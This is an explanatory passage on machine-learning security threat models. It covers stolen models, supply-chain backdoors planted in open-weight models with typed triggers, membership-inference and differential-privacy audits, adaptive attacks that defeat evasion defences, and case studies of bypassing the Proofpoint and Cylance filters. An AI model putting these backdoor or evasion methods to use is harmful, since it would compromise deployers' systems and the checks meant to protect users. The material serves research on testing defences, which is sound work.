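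How much a thief gains by stealing a model depends partly on which models anyone can download. In May 2026, Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap on its capabilities index was 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that the lag had widened slightly since October 2025. For cyber capabilities, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months as of October 2026.

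On these figures, someone who steals a newly released model gets a lead of several months over people who wait for an open model of similar ability. The lead could be longer if the developer hasn't released the stolen model yet. The short lag also means the safeguards on open-weight models apply to capabilities that were at the frontier only recently.

Encryption could in principle prevent people who have a model's file from using or changing the model without permission. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes early proposals under which people could run or modify a model only after an authorised decryption step. If the keys stayed secret, a stolen file would also be much less useful. Nobody has yet demonstrated these methods on models of frontier size.

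### Altered models that others deploy

An attacker might download an open-weight model, plant a backdoor in it and upload the result for others to deploy. The attacker doesn't need access to the victim's computers, because the victim installs the altered model. Vassilev and colleagues class this attack as model poisoning through the supply chain, and warn that organisations become more vulnerable to it as they rely more on models trained by others.

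The supplier has more control than the other attackers who planted backdoors, because it sets the parameters directly and can test the backdoor as often as necessary before uploading the file. The attacker studied by Hu and colleagues could only add documents to the training data, and a malicious client in federated learning has to contend with updates from honest clients.

The supplier can't alter copies of the model that people have already downloaded, and may not know who uses them or be able to send them requests. The supplier doesn't need to send requests if the backdoor's trigger is something victims type themselves, such as a file path with their company's name. The organisation that deploys the model may also fine-tune it, which could weaken the backdoor, although the backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted often survived later training.

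The deployer also has white-box access, but reading billions of parameters doesn't reveal how the model will respond to a phrase that nobody has tested. Checking the file's cryptographic hash can reveal whether an attacker altered a trusted developer's model on its way to the user. If the publisher is the attacker, the hash will match even though the model contains a backdoor.

A supplier can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on harmless data. Its harmfulness score then averaged 0.35, compared with 0.85 after malicious attacks. An organisation that deploys somebody else's fine-tuned version therefore needs to test the safeguards again, even if it trusts the supplier and the original model was safe.

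## Privacy tests with progressively stronger attackers

In membership inference, an attacker who can download or query a model tries to find out whether a record they already have was in its training set. The answer can itself be sensitive, for example if everyone in the training set was a patient at the same clinic. But Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024) point out in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* that membership alone is usually not a serious risk, and that researchers mostly use it to measure how much a model leaks. Membership inference is easy to define and fits well with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on what any attacker can learn about one record. Researchers can therefore keep the training algorithm and the attacker's goal the same, add knowledge or capability one step at a time, and compare the results with that limit.

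### Guessing from the loss

The simplest attack uses the loss. Training lowers the loss on the training records, so a low loss suggests that a record was in the training set. In the lender's first training example, one step on the borrower who repaid lowered the loss on that record from 4 to about 3.1. Anyone who can see the borrower's score and knows that they repaid can calculate the loss and guess "member" if it falls below a threshold.

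A low loss can also mean that the record is easy to predict, so stronger attacks estimate what the loss would have been if the model had not been trained on the record. The attacker trains comparison models, some with the record and some without it, and checks which group the target model resembles in its loss on the record. The attacker needs data similar to the target model's training data and enough computing power to train the comparison models.

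### A limit that covers every attacker

Differential privacy is a property of a training algorithm. Let D be a dataset, D′ the same dataset with one record added, and M(D) the result of training on D, which is partly random. The algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D) ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. Epsilon (ε) limits how much one record can change the probability of any result. If ε is 0 and δ is negligible, the record makes almost no difference. If ε is 1, it can make a result at most 2.7 times as likely, and if ε is 10, about 22,000 times. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for failure. The limit holds however much the attacker knows about the other records and however much computing power they have, because nothing they do with the result can increase what it reveals.

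The most common way to train a neural network with this guarantee is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which caps the length of each record's gradient and then adds random noise. The lender's first training example gave slopes of −4, −8 and −4, a gradient of length about 9.8. A cap of 1 shrinks the slopes to −0.41, −0.82 and −0.41. Adding noise on a similar scale then makes it hard to tell whether the borrower in that example was in the data.

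The proof behind DP-SGD's epsilon allows for an attacker who sees the model after every step and can insert gradients. Most real attackers can do much less. An audit measures how much a particular attacker can learn.

### Turning guesses into epsilon

The auditor trains many models, some on D and some on D′, and the attacker guesses which dataset each one learned from. Let S be the set of results that lead the attacker to guess D′. The true positive rate (TPR) is then Pr[M(D′) ∈ S], and the false positive rate (FPR) is Pr[M(D) ∈ S]. Putting these into the definition gives TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ, and therefore

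ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

Suppose the attacker detects the record in 30 per cent of the models that trained on it, and wrongly reports it in 5 per cent of those that didn't. If δ is negligible, epsilon is at least ln(0.30 / 0.05), or 1.79. The same reasoning applied to guesses that the record was absent gives a bound of only about 0.3, so the auditor uses 1.79. A developer's claim that epsilon is 1 would therefore be false, perhaps because of a bug in the code. A claim of 4 would be consistent with the result, but the audit wouldn't confirm it, because a better attacker might have raised the bound above 4.

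The two rates are estimates from a limited number of models, so auditors have to allow for chance. Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021) calculate in *Adversary Instantiation* that even an attacker who guessed right in every one of 1,000 trials could not demonstrate an epsilon above 5.60.

### Six attackers against one algorithm

Nasr and colleagues audited DP-SGD with six attackers on MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and Purchase shopping records. The table shows what each attacker has that the previous one lacked.

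| Attacker | Addition | Type of addition | Measured epsilon | Theoretical limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API access | Queries the finished model about a randomly chosen record | Starting point | 0.31 (CIFAR-10) | 4 |
| Static poisoning | Designs the record | Capability | About a tenth of the limit | Various |
| Intermediate models | Sees the model after every training step | Knowledge | 0.25 (Purchase) | 2 |
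| Adaptive poisoning | Designs a new record for every step | Capability | 0.37 (Purchase) | 2 |
| Gradient | Inserts a gradient directly | Capability | 0.3 | 1 |
| Dataset | Chooses all the other records | Capability | 3.6 | 4 |

The first attacker compares the loss on the record with a threshold. On CIFAR-10 the true positive rate was 1.7 per cent and the false positive rate 0.2 per cent. Those rates alone would give an epsilon of 2.14, but allowing for chance reduces it to 0.31, so the low figure partly reflects the number of trials. The API experiments alone took 3,000 hours of computing on graphics processors (GPUs). On MNIST this attacker did little better than guessing, perhaps because the digits are so similar that adding or removing one hardly changes the model.

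The second attacker trains shadow models with the same settings as the target, then alters an ordinary record to raise those models' loss on it. Training on such an unusual record should change a model more than training on an ordinary one. This attacker did better than the first on all three datasets.

The third attacker's only advantage is knowledge. It sees every intermediate model, so it can use the average or highest loss on the record during training instead of just the final loss. This improved the results only slightly.

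The fourth attacker keeps one record out of the training data as a test record. At each step, the attacker looks at the current model and designs a training record to change the model's loss on the test record as much as possible. The measured epsilon on Purchase rose from 0.25 to 0.37. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the attacker needed to be able to change the data at each step to use the intermediate models effectively.

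The fifth attacker designs a gradient instead of a record. It watches the first few steps to find the parameters that change least, then pushes half of them up and the other half down, as far as the cap allows. Later, it reads the weights to see whether the two halves have moved apart. The earlier attackers all used only the loss, even the two that could read the weights at every step. The small gain from intermediate models therefore came from only one way of using them, and a better method might have gained more.

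The sixth attacker also removes the other records' influence. It labels random inputs with whatever the untrained model outputs, so these records produce almost no gradient. It sets the size of each training step to zero, so that noise from one step can't affect the next. These settings are useless for training a real model, but the privacy guarantee has to hold for them too. The measured epsilon was 3.6 against a theoretical limit of 4, so a better proof can't lower the limit much without assuming a weaker attacker.

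The five exact figures are about 8, 12, 18, 30 and 90 per cent of their limits. They are only roughly comparable, because the limits and sometimes the datasets differ. Nasr and colleagues also ran the last attack a million times and most of the others 1,000 times, so its result needed a smaller allowance for chance. They describe the benefit of choosing the dataset as significant in one passage and marginal in another.

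Some of these attackers are more realistic than others. A customer of a hosted model has the same access as the first attacker. Like the fifth attacker, a client in federated learning sees intermediate models and can send any gradient. The sixth is useful mainly for testing the proof.

### Choosing where training starts

Later audits came closer to the limit with less extreme attackers. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) nearly reached that limit on ordinary datasets, with an attacker who sees every update. Its method needs two training runs, while earlier audits needed thousands, and it found bugs that those audits had missed.

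That still left a large gap for attackers who see only the finished model. *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Annamalai and De Cristofaro, 2024) narrowed it by letting the attacker choose the model's initial parameters, which is allowed because DP-SGD's guarantee holds for any starting point. The attacker trains a model without privacy on similar data, and the private training starts from that model's parameters. The model already handles ordinary records well, so they produce small gradients and the attacker's unusual record, a blank image, stands out.

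| Data | Ordinary starting point | Starting point chosen by the attacker | Theoretical limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.41 | 6.48 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.69 | 4.96 | 10 |

Annamalai and De Cristofaro call this attacker black-box. The attacker receives the final parameters but uses them only to calculate the loss on one record, so query access to that loss would be enough. The improvement came from a capability, control over the initial parameters, and from the similar data the attacker used to prepare them. This attacker is realistic when an organisation fine-tunes a public model on private records, because the model's publisher chose the initial parameters.

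The figures aren't directly comparable with those of Nasr and colleagues, because Annamalai and De Cristofaro used a different conversion from the attacker's guesses to epsilon. They trained only 100 models with the record and 100 without it, too few for the simple audit formula to give an epsilon above about 3.3. Their conversion is based on how DP-SGD's noise behaves and can demonstrate a higher epsilon from the same guesses. Both columns of the table use it, so the starting points can be compared fairly.

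When the limit was 1, the same audit measured only 0.08 on MNIST and 0.00 on CIFAR-10. Annamalai and De Cristofaro attribute this to the small number of models. Auditing took about 16 GPU hours for a small MNIST model and 50 for a CIFAR-10 model, and they warn that auditing large models may be too expensive for anyone but huge companies. They note that audits using a single training run had produced only loose estimates, a problem that *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (2025) addresses.

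### Whether parameters add anything to the loss

Most of these attackers used only the loss, even when they had the parameters. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019) had given a theoretical reason in *White-box vs Black-box*, where they proved that, under certain assumptions, the best possible membership test depends on the model only through its loss.

Their main assumption concerns the randomness of training. They suppose that the probability of ending with parameters θ is proportional to

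exp(−(1/T) · Σ ℓ(θ, zᵢ))

where ℓ(θ, zᵢ) is the loss on training record zᵢ and T measures how random the training is. Two sets of parameters with the same total loss are then equally likely.

To test a record z₁, the attacker compares how likely θ is if z₁ was in the training set with how likely it is if z₁ wasn't. The losses on all the other records appear in both cases and cancel out, which leaves

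score = (τ(z₁) − ℓ(θ, z₁)) / T

where τ(z₁) is roughly the typical loss on z₁ among models that haven't trained on it. A score of zero tells the attacker nothing new. Suppose T is 1, the typical loss is 3 and the target's loss is 1. The score is 2, and an attacker who had thought membership as likely as not should now put it at 88 per cent. The parameters matter only through the loss, so an attacker who can get the loss from a query gains nothing by reading them.

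The theorem's black-box attacker sees the loss on the correct label and knows the architecture, the training procedure and the kind of data. A customer who sees only the top label has less information, so the theorem doesn't show that this customer can attack as well as someone who has the weights.

Nobody can calculate τ exactly, because it is an average over all the models that training might have produced. Sablayrolles and colleagues therefore tested approximations. On a small network trained on CIFAR-10, a single threshold for every image distinguished members from non-members with 77.1 per cent accuracy. Separate thresholds for each image, estimated from 30 shadow models, raised the accuracy only to 77.6 per cent.

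One of their approximations does use the parameters. It compares the target's parameters with those of a model trained on separate data, and checks whether they differ in the direction that training on z₁ would have moved them. In the smallest of their tests on logistic regressions, it was 57.0 per cent accurate, compared with 54.4 for a single loss threshold. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a single threshold isn't the best possible test, but it shows that parameters can be a useful shortcut. The method doesn't work on neural networks, because two networks can behave identically with very different parameters.

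### The reply of 2024

Suri and colleagues argue that the assumption about training is wrong for most models because it applies to a special procedure that adds carefully designed noise and takes ever smaller steps. Ordinary training takes a limited number of steps, often large ones, and its randomness comes from which records fall into each batch. Using recent theory about this process, they show that the probability of ending with particular parameters also depends on gradients and on curvature, which is how quickly the gradients change. The best test therefore requires the parameters and settings such as the step size. Their derivation also assumes, among other things, that removing one record barely changes the curvature.

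A simplified version of the lender's model shows how an attacker can find evidence that a record was in the training file, even when the record's loss alone wouldn't reveal it. If training uses the whole file at every step, the parameters stop changing when the slopes from all the records add up to zero. Suppose an attacker knows the weights and every record except one, and calculates that the known records' slopes for the constant add up to 3. If a candidate for the missing record has a slope of −3, including it brings the total to zero, so it was probably in the file.

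Real training never settles so exactly. Suri and colleagues derived the Inverse Hessian Attack, which estimates how strongly the record would pull the parameters and how that pull relates to that of the other records, then combines this with the loss. The Hessian is the matrix of curvatures. They compared the attack with a simple loss threshold and with LiRA, a leading black-box attack that uses comparison models. The table shows the share of members each attack found when it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of non-members. Guessing would find 1 per cent of members at that error rate.

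| Data | Loss threshold | LiRA | Inverse Hessian Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase records | 0.97% | 4.70% | 13.69% |
| MNIST, odd or even digits | 0.97% | 2.77% | 2.61% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing images) | 1.00% | 2.98% | 4.06% |

The new attack did much better than LiRA on shopping records, a little better on clothing and slightly worse on digits. But its attacker knows all the other records in the training set, which LiRA's doesn't. Its performance falls severely without that knowledge, and Suri and colleagues say the comparison shouldn't count as evidence that the attack is better for real adversaries. They present the attack as a tool for auditors, who may have the whole dataset.

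They tried to isolate the effect of access to the parameters by giving a black-box attack the same knowledge of the other records. On a smaller set of shopping records, they measured how often each attack ranked a member above a non-member, where guessing gives 50 per cent. The Inverse Hessian Attack scored 79.1 per cent and the black-box attack 73.7 per cent, so they attribute most of the advantage to the parameters. That conclusion is doubtful, because ordinary LiRA scored 76.7 per cent without the extra knowledge. The black-box attack evidently used that knowledge poorly, and a better one might match the Inverse Hessian Attack.

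The experiment was also small. Suri and colleagues trained 128 models, all either logistic regressions or networks with one hidden layer of 6 or 32 units. The shopping model has about 22,500 parameters, so its Hessian has roughly 500 million entries, and that number grows with the square of the parameter count. An approximation that avoids calculating the full Hessian worked almost as well on 10,000 records, but this result may not hold for large language models.

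*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) cites the 2019 result as a reason to study only black-box attacks, which it describes as nearly as effective as white-box ones. The theorem supports this choice less than the citation suggests, because its assumption doesn't describe ordinary training. A better reason is that few outside attackers have both the weights and the rest of the training set.

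### Data and computing power as resources

A black-box attack can take a lot of computation if it relies on training comparison models. In the experiment by Suri and colleagues, LiRA used 127 comparison models for each target, about half of which had been trained on the record in question. The black-box attack with extra knowledge needed 100 new models for every record it tested. The Inverse Hessian Attack used no comparison models, so an attacker with the parameters and the other training records doesn't need the computing power and spare data that such models require.

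The data for comparison models must be similar to the target's training set but, according to Wu and Cao, should hardly overlap with it. An attacker who doesn't know that training set can't easily check either condition. If the comparison data differs too much, the attacker may mistake a difference in subject or style for a sign of membership.

Training a comparison model is harder when the target is a large language model, because few people could afford to train even one comparable model from scratch. Fine-tuned models are easier targets, since an attacker who knows the starting model only has to repeat the fine-tuning. Wu and Cao describe an attack in which the attacker queries the target and trains the comparison model on the text it generates, so no separate dataset is needed. However, the generated text may resemble the real training data so closely that the comparison model behaves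 as if it had seen the same records.

Other attacks on language models need no comparison model. For example, Min-K% Prob averages the log probabilities that the target model assigns to the least likely words in a passage. A passage from the training data should contain fewer words with very low probabilities. The attack takes little computation, but the attacker has to choose the percentage of words and the threshold in advance, and needs an interface that reveals the probabilities.

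An attacker with no access to a model may still hold useful data. Plasencia Palacios, Boudewijn and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics*, study artificial records that a model generates from real ones and that organisations publish in place of the originals. They list the attacker's resources as the published records, access to the model, and auxiliary information, such as some facts about people in the original data. They note that attackers seldom have even black-box access to the model.

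Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, whether data is anonymous depends on the means that someone is reasonably likely to use to identify a person, given the cost, the time and the available technology. Differential privacy's guarantee doesn't depend on the attacker's resources, so it doesn't weaken when computing power becomes cheaper or more data leaks.

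## Which attacker a defence should be tested against

Differential privacy provably limits what any attacker can learn, so nobody has to predict who will attack. Most defences against evasion have no such proof, so whoever tests them has to choose an attacker. Many researchers choose one who knows everything about the defence. Others reply that real attackers rarely know that much, and that preparing for one who does can cost more than it saves.

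### The case for assuming full knowledge

The assumption that an attacker knows how a defence works comes from cryptography. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns everything about it except the key. Many people have to know how a cipher works, so the method is hard to keep secret and hard to replace, whereas a leaked key is easy to change. Google followed this principle with Gmail's file classifier when it published the defence and kept only the key secret. Most machine-learning models have no key, and keeping their weights secret is a poor substitute because an attacker may be able to train a surrogate model that makes the same mistakes.

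Vassilev and colleagues accept that white-box attacks rely on very strong assumptions, but say the main reason to study them is to test a system against the worst-case attacker and to evaluate possible defences. If a defence withstands an attacker who knows everything about the system, an attacker with the same capabilities and less knowledge shouldn't do better. But a defence that has only withstood attackers who didn't know how it works may fail as soon as one finds out.

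Full knowledge of a defence is useful in a test only if the tester uses it to design the attack. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, recommend testing with an adaptive attacker, who designs the attack after the defence is complete and is bound only by the limits in the threat model. They also point out that one working attack is enough to break a defence, so a defender has to show that none exists.

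### Defences that hid the gradient

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The designers of each one claimed it worked against white-box attackers. Seven relied on making the gradient useless to an attacker, and Athalye and colleagues completely defeated six of those and partly defeated the seventh.

Hiding the gradient offers little protection, as the lender's formula shows. Suppose the lender rounds every score down to a whole number. A tiny rise in income now usually leaves the score unchanged, so the slope is zero and an attacker who follows slopes can't tell which way to change the inputs. But the formula is still 2a − b − 1, and raising a by 0.5 still gets the refused applicant the loan. An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when calculating slopes and apply it when checking the result. Athalye and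 colleagues used this method against several of the defences.

Other defences altered each image at random before classifying it, which made the slope from a single attempt misleading. The attacker can overcome this by averaging the slopes over many random alterations. A few defences put the image through such a long chain of calculations that the slopes shrank to almost nothing or became enormous. In that case, the attacker can replace the chain with a simpler calculation that gives similar results.

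The table shows how often the defended models still classified attacked images correctly.

| Defence | Designers' test | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Turning each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | 50% | 0% |
| The same, with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Resizing and padding the image at random | 32.8% | 0% |
| Replacing the image with a more typical one nearby | 46% | 9% |

The designers of the random resizing had considered a stronger attack but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". The two defences that didn't hide gradients were both forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues couldn't disprove the claims for either. The better one still classified 47 per cent of attacked images correctly. Adding the rows of ones and zeros to adversarial training made it worse, because the designers of that combination had trained the model on attacks that were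 too weak.

If attackers with less access do better than those with more, the defence is often hiding the gradient. The model that had 80 per cent accuracy in its designers' white-box test had only 67 per cent on images made by attacking a different model. An attacker who has the model can do anything that an attacker without it can, so the designers' attack must have been weak. Testers also have reason to suspect a hidden gradient if random guesses find successful changes that the gradient attack misses, or if the gradient attack sometimes fails even with no limit on how much it may change the image.

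### Why some query attacks did better

Designers responded by testing their defences with adaptive attacks. According to Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, the share who did so rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They studied thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and got past every one. Designers had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adjusting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that each illustrated a different idea, so the thirteen aren't a random sample, but they reported on every defence they selected.

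One of the thirteen was a detector that added random noise to an image and checked how much the model's scores changed, on the theory that attacked images are more sensitive to noise. Its designers reported that it caught 71 per cent of attacked images. Tramèr and colleagues altered the attacked image until the model gave it nearly the same scores as an ordinary image of a different class. The detector then caught 17 per cent, and it caught none when they also accounted for the noise in their attack.

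Another defence kept only the largest values in each layer of the network and set the rest to zero. A slight change to the image alters which values survive, so the network's scores jump up and down, and the gradient at one point is almost useless for predicting the scores a little further away. The designers tested the defence with gradient attacks and with attacks transferred from a separately trained copy, and reported 50 per cent accuracy when they combined it with adversarial training.

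Tramèr and colleagues reasoned that a query attack might work better, because it measures how the output changes over a distance. For example, someone who queries the lender's rounded formula at a = 1 and a = 2 sees the score rise by 2, although the slope at both points is useless. Tramèr and colleagues estimated the average slope around the image from 20,000 random variations and repeated this for 100 steps, which reduced accuracy to 0.16 per cent. The attack needs about two million variations per image, so it suits someone with their own copy of the model far better than a customer who pays for each query. Attacks that use only labels can also succeed against such a defence, since they never need the slope.

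Later defences have done little better. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks keep breaking newly proposed defences. Adversarial training has withstood these attacks, but it reduces accuracy, becomes harder to use as models grow and doesn't protect against kinds of change not used in training. Some defences are proven to work, but typically only against changes too small for a person to notice. For language models, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals).

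### The case that real attackers are simpler

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that real attackers use simple tactics and that researchers spend too much effort on complicated ones. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no incident in which the attacker used gradients. They also obtained data from a security company whose deep learning system detects phishing websites. In July 2022 the system was uncertain about 9,000 pages, which experts had to check by hand.

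Most of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a small number of the others and found tricks that have been known for decades. This is good evidence that simple tricks still work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses gradients. An attacker who used gradients well could make the detector confident that a phishing page was harmless, so the experts would never see it. The incident database likewise contains only what people noticed and reported. In their slides, Apruzzese and colleagues answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)."

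There is better evidence that researchers measure the effort and expense of an attack badly. In a 2021 contest, teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector that they could only query, using as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, but the third-placed team submitted first and the winner last. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Counting queries therefore missed the time people had spent. Of 88 papers on attacking machine learning at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave a cost in dollars.

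Real systems also contain more than one model. Facebook's spam detection has several layers, and the first layers are meant to stop attacks that need many queries. The system responds after a delay, so a spammer can't easily tell which message caused which response.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 people who work with AI what access outsiders have to their systems. Only 4.1 per cent gave outsiders both the model and the ability to submit inputs, which a white-box evasion attack needs. The share was 34.6 per cent for a black-box attack, which doesn't require the model. The table compares the number of queries respondents allowed with the number needed in 11 papers on black-box evasion.

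| Queries | Respondents who allow this many | Papers that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| No limit | 15.6% | – |

The remaining 19.1 per cent didn't answer. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers concentrate on a range that is rare in practice. But an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on systems that allow more, which are about 24 per cent of systems by these figures.

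The survey ran from April to July 2023, and the researchers recruited respondents through social media, professional groups and personal contacts. It measures the access organisations believe they give, which may be less than an attacker can get. Almost half the respondents said they fine-tune models from third parties. If the original model is public, an attacker could use it as a surrogate without access to the fine-tuned version.

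elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, go further for one kind of system. A network intrusion detection system watches traffic for signs of an attack. They say outsiders have neither the gradients of such a system nor the ability to query it. They support this by citing their own earlier paper, *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), without measuring how much access outsiders have to deployed systems. The earlier paper in turn cites the failure of Apruzzese and colleagues to find an attacker who computes gradients.

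elShehaby and Matrawy tested about 2,200 configurations of a detector on one dataset, using only white-box attackers with gradients. With the largest changes to the traffic, attacks succeeded less than 30 per cent of the time against a simple detector, compared with more than 50 per cent against deeper ones with adversarial training. The simple detector used ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero. They say that ReLU helps because its slope is zero for those numbers, which hides the gradient. Athalye and colleagues had found that attackers can often get round this kind of protection. elShehaby and Matrawy also expect real attackers to make blind changes without gradients, but they didn't test any attacks of that kind.

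### Two attacks on security products

Two attacks from 2019 support parts of both arguments. Security researchers carried them out, so they show what attackers could do but are not evidence that criminals were doing it.

Proofpoint sells a filter that scores emails for spam and other threats. Will Pearce and Nick Landers noticed that it wrote its scores into the email headers, the technical lines that most recipients never read. They sent many emails through the filter, collected the scores and trained a surrogate model on them. The surrogate showed them which words improved a score, and they used those words in malicious emails that the real filter then rated favourably. They began with no knowledge of the filter's weights or training data. They needed only to send emails and read the headers, because the headers worked like an interface that returns scores.

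Cylance's antivirus product ran on its customers' computers, so researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber could study a copy on their own machine. From its logs and code, they worked out how it scored files and found a second mechanism that could overrule the main model in favour of certain trusted programs, including a video game. When they added text from the game to the end of malicious files, the product accepted many of them as safe. They could exploit the mechanism this way because malware usually still runs with extra text at the end of the file.

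Apruzzese and colleagues are right about the tactics in both cases, since adding certain words or strings is an old trick. But secrecy protected neither product. Proofpoint didn't offer its filter as a service for answering queries, and Cylance didn't intend its customers to read the scoring rules. A survey respondent at either company might well have said that outsiders had no access to the model.

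The Cylance case also shows that "full knowledge" should include the whole system. A tester who had the main model's weights but ran only gradient attacks on it could have missed the mechanism that overrode its output.

### Matching the attacker to the purpose

If a developer wants to find the worst weaknesses, the tester should have the weights, the code, the filters and any exceptions, and should try attacks with and without gradients. Athalye and colleagues add that it makes no sense to limit the attacker's computing power artificially, because a defence is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. Apruzzese and colleagues give more weight to the resources an attack requires, because real attackers choose the working method that requires the fewest. Both views are reasonable, depending on how much extra effort the attack takes. An extra few seconds won't deter an attacker,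 but a malware author may well give up if an attack takes months of an expert's time.

Estimating present risk requires evidence about how often attackers try and how much damage they do. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, offer a simple calculation. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and that attacks make no difference to the robust one. If all errors cost the same, the robust model is worth using only if

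z < A · p

If accuracy is 95 per cent and attacks make up 1 per cent of inputs, the robust model can lose at most 0.95 percentage points. Adversarial training lowered the accuracy of Gmail's file classifier from 99 to 97 per cent, so by this formula it would be worthwhile only if attacks made up more than about 2 per cent of files.

But a successful attack often costs more than an ordinary mistake. Raff and colleagues give the example of a loan that the lender can't recover because a fraudster has moved the money abroad. If an attack costs k times as much as an ordinary error, their equation gives a limit of

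z < k · A · p / (1 − p + k · p)

When k is 10, the robust model can lose 8.7 points instead of 0.95. The answer therefore depends heavily on costs and attack rates that few organisations know. The attack rate can also jump when somebody publishes an attack method, so an estimate of present risk may soon be out of date.

A fair comparison of defences gives every attacker the same goal, access and permitted changes. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) tests nine defences this way, against an adaptive attacker of varying strength who doesn't have the model. This is useful for finding out whether defences that fail against white-box attackers still help against weaker ones. Apruzzese and colleagues also value such defences because they think attackers with limited knowledge are more common.

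Each defence may need a different attack, even when every attacker has the same access. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences they tested, so a fixed set of attacks would favour whichever defence was most unusual. Athalye and colleagues recommend trying several attacks on each image and counting the defence as beaten on that image if any of them works. For example, if two attacks succeed on opposite halves of the images, the defence has protected none of them.

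An attacker in any of these tests may not need gradients. Nasr and colleagues suggest that someone attacking Gmail's file classifier could try random changes and keep the best. Gradients mainly speed up the search, so a test that uses them can still be informative about attackers who never compute them.

### A short form for stating a threat model

Athalye and colleagues list what an attacker might know rather than offer another definition of "white-box" and "black-box". Their list covers the architecture, the weights, the training algorithm, the training data, any randomness in the defence, and what a query returns. They think a convincing threat model should give the attacker at least the architecture, the training algorithm and query access. That is a sensible minimum for finding weaknesses, though a quarter of Grosse and colleagues' respondents said they gave outsiders no access to data,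 queries, model or outputs.

The form below adds what the attacker can change and how the attacker learned what they know. The right-hand column describes the Proofpoint attack.

| Entry | What to state | Proofpoint, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Worst case, present risk or comparison | Finding a weakness |
| System | Every part that the attack has to get past | The email filter, including the headers it writes |
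| Goal | The result that counts as success | A malicious email with a favourable score |
| Knowledge at the start | Architecture, weights, training data, features, defences | That the filter scores emails; no weights or training data |
| Knowledge gained | What the attacker learns, and how | Which words affect the score, from a surrogate trained on the headers |
| Queries | Number allowed, and what each returns | Many emails; numerical scores |
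| Changes to inputs | What the attacker can alter, and what must stay the same | The wording of their own emails, which must still deceive the recipient |
| Changes to training or the model | Data, labels, parameters, code | None |
| Resources | Computing power, money and people's time | Enough to send the emails and train a surrogate |
| Test of success | On a surrogate, a copy or the deployed system | On the real filter |

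If Proofpoint had kept the scores out of the headers, an attacker sending the same emails could have learned only whether each one arrived, and the entry for queries would be different.
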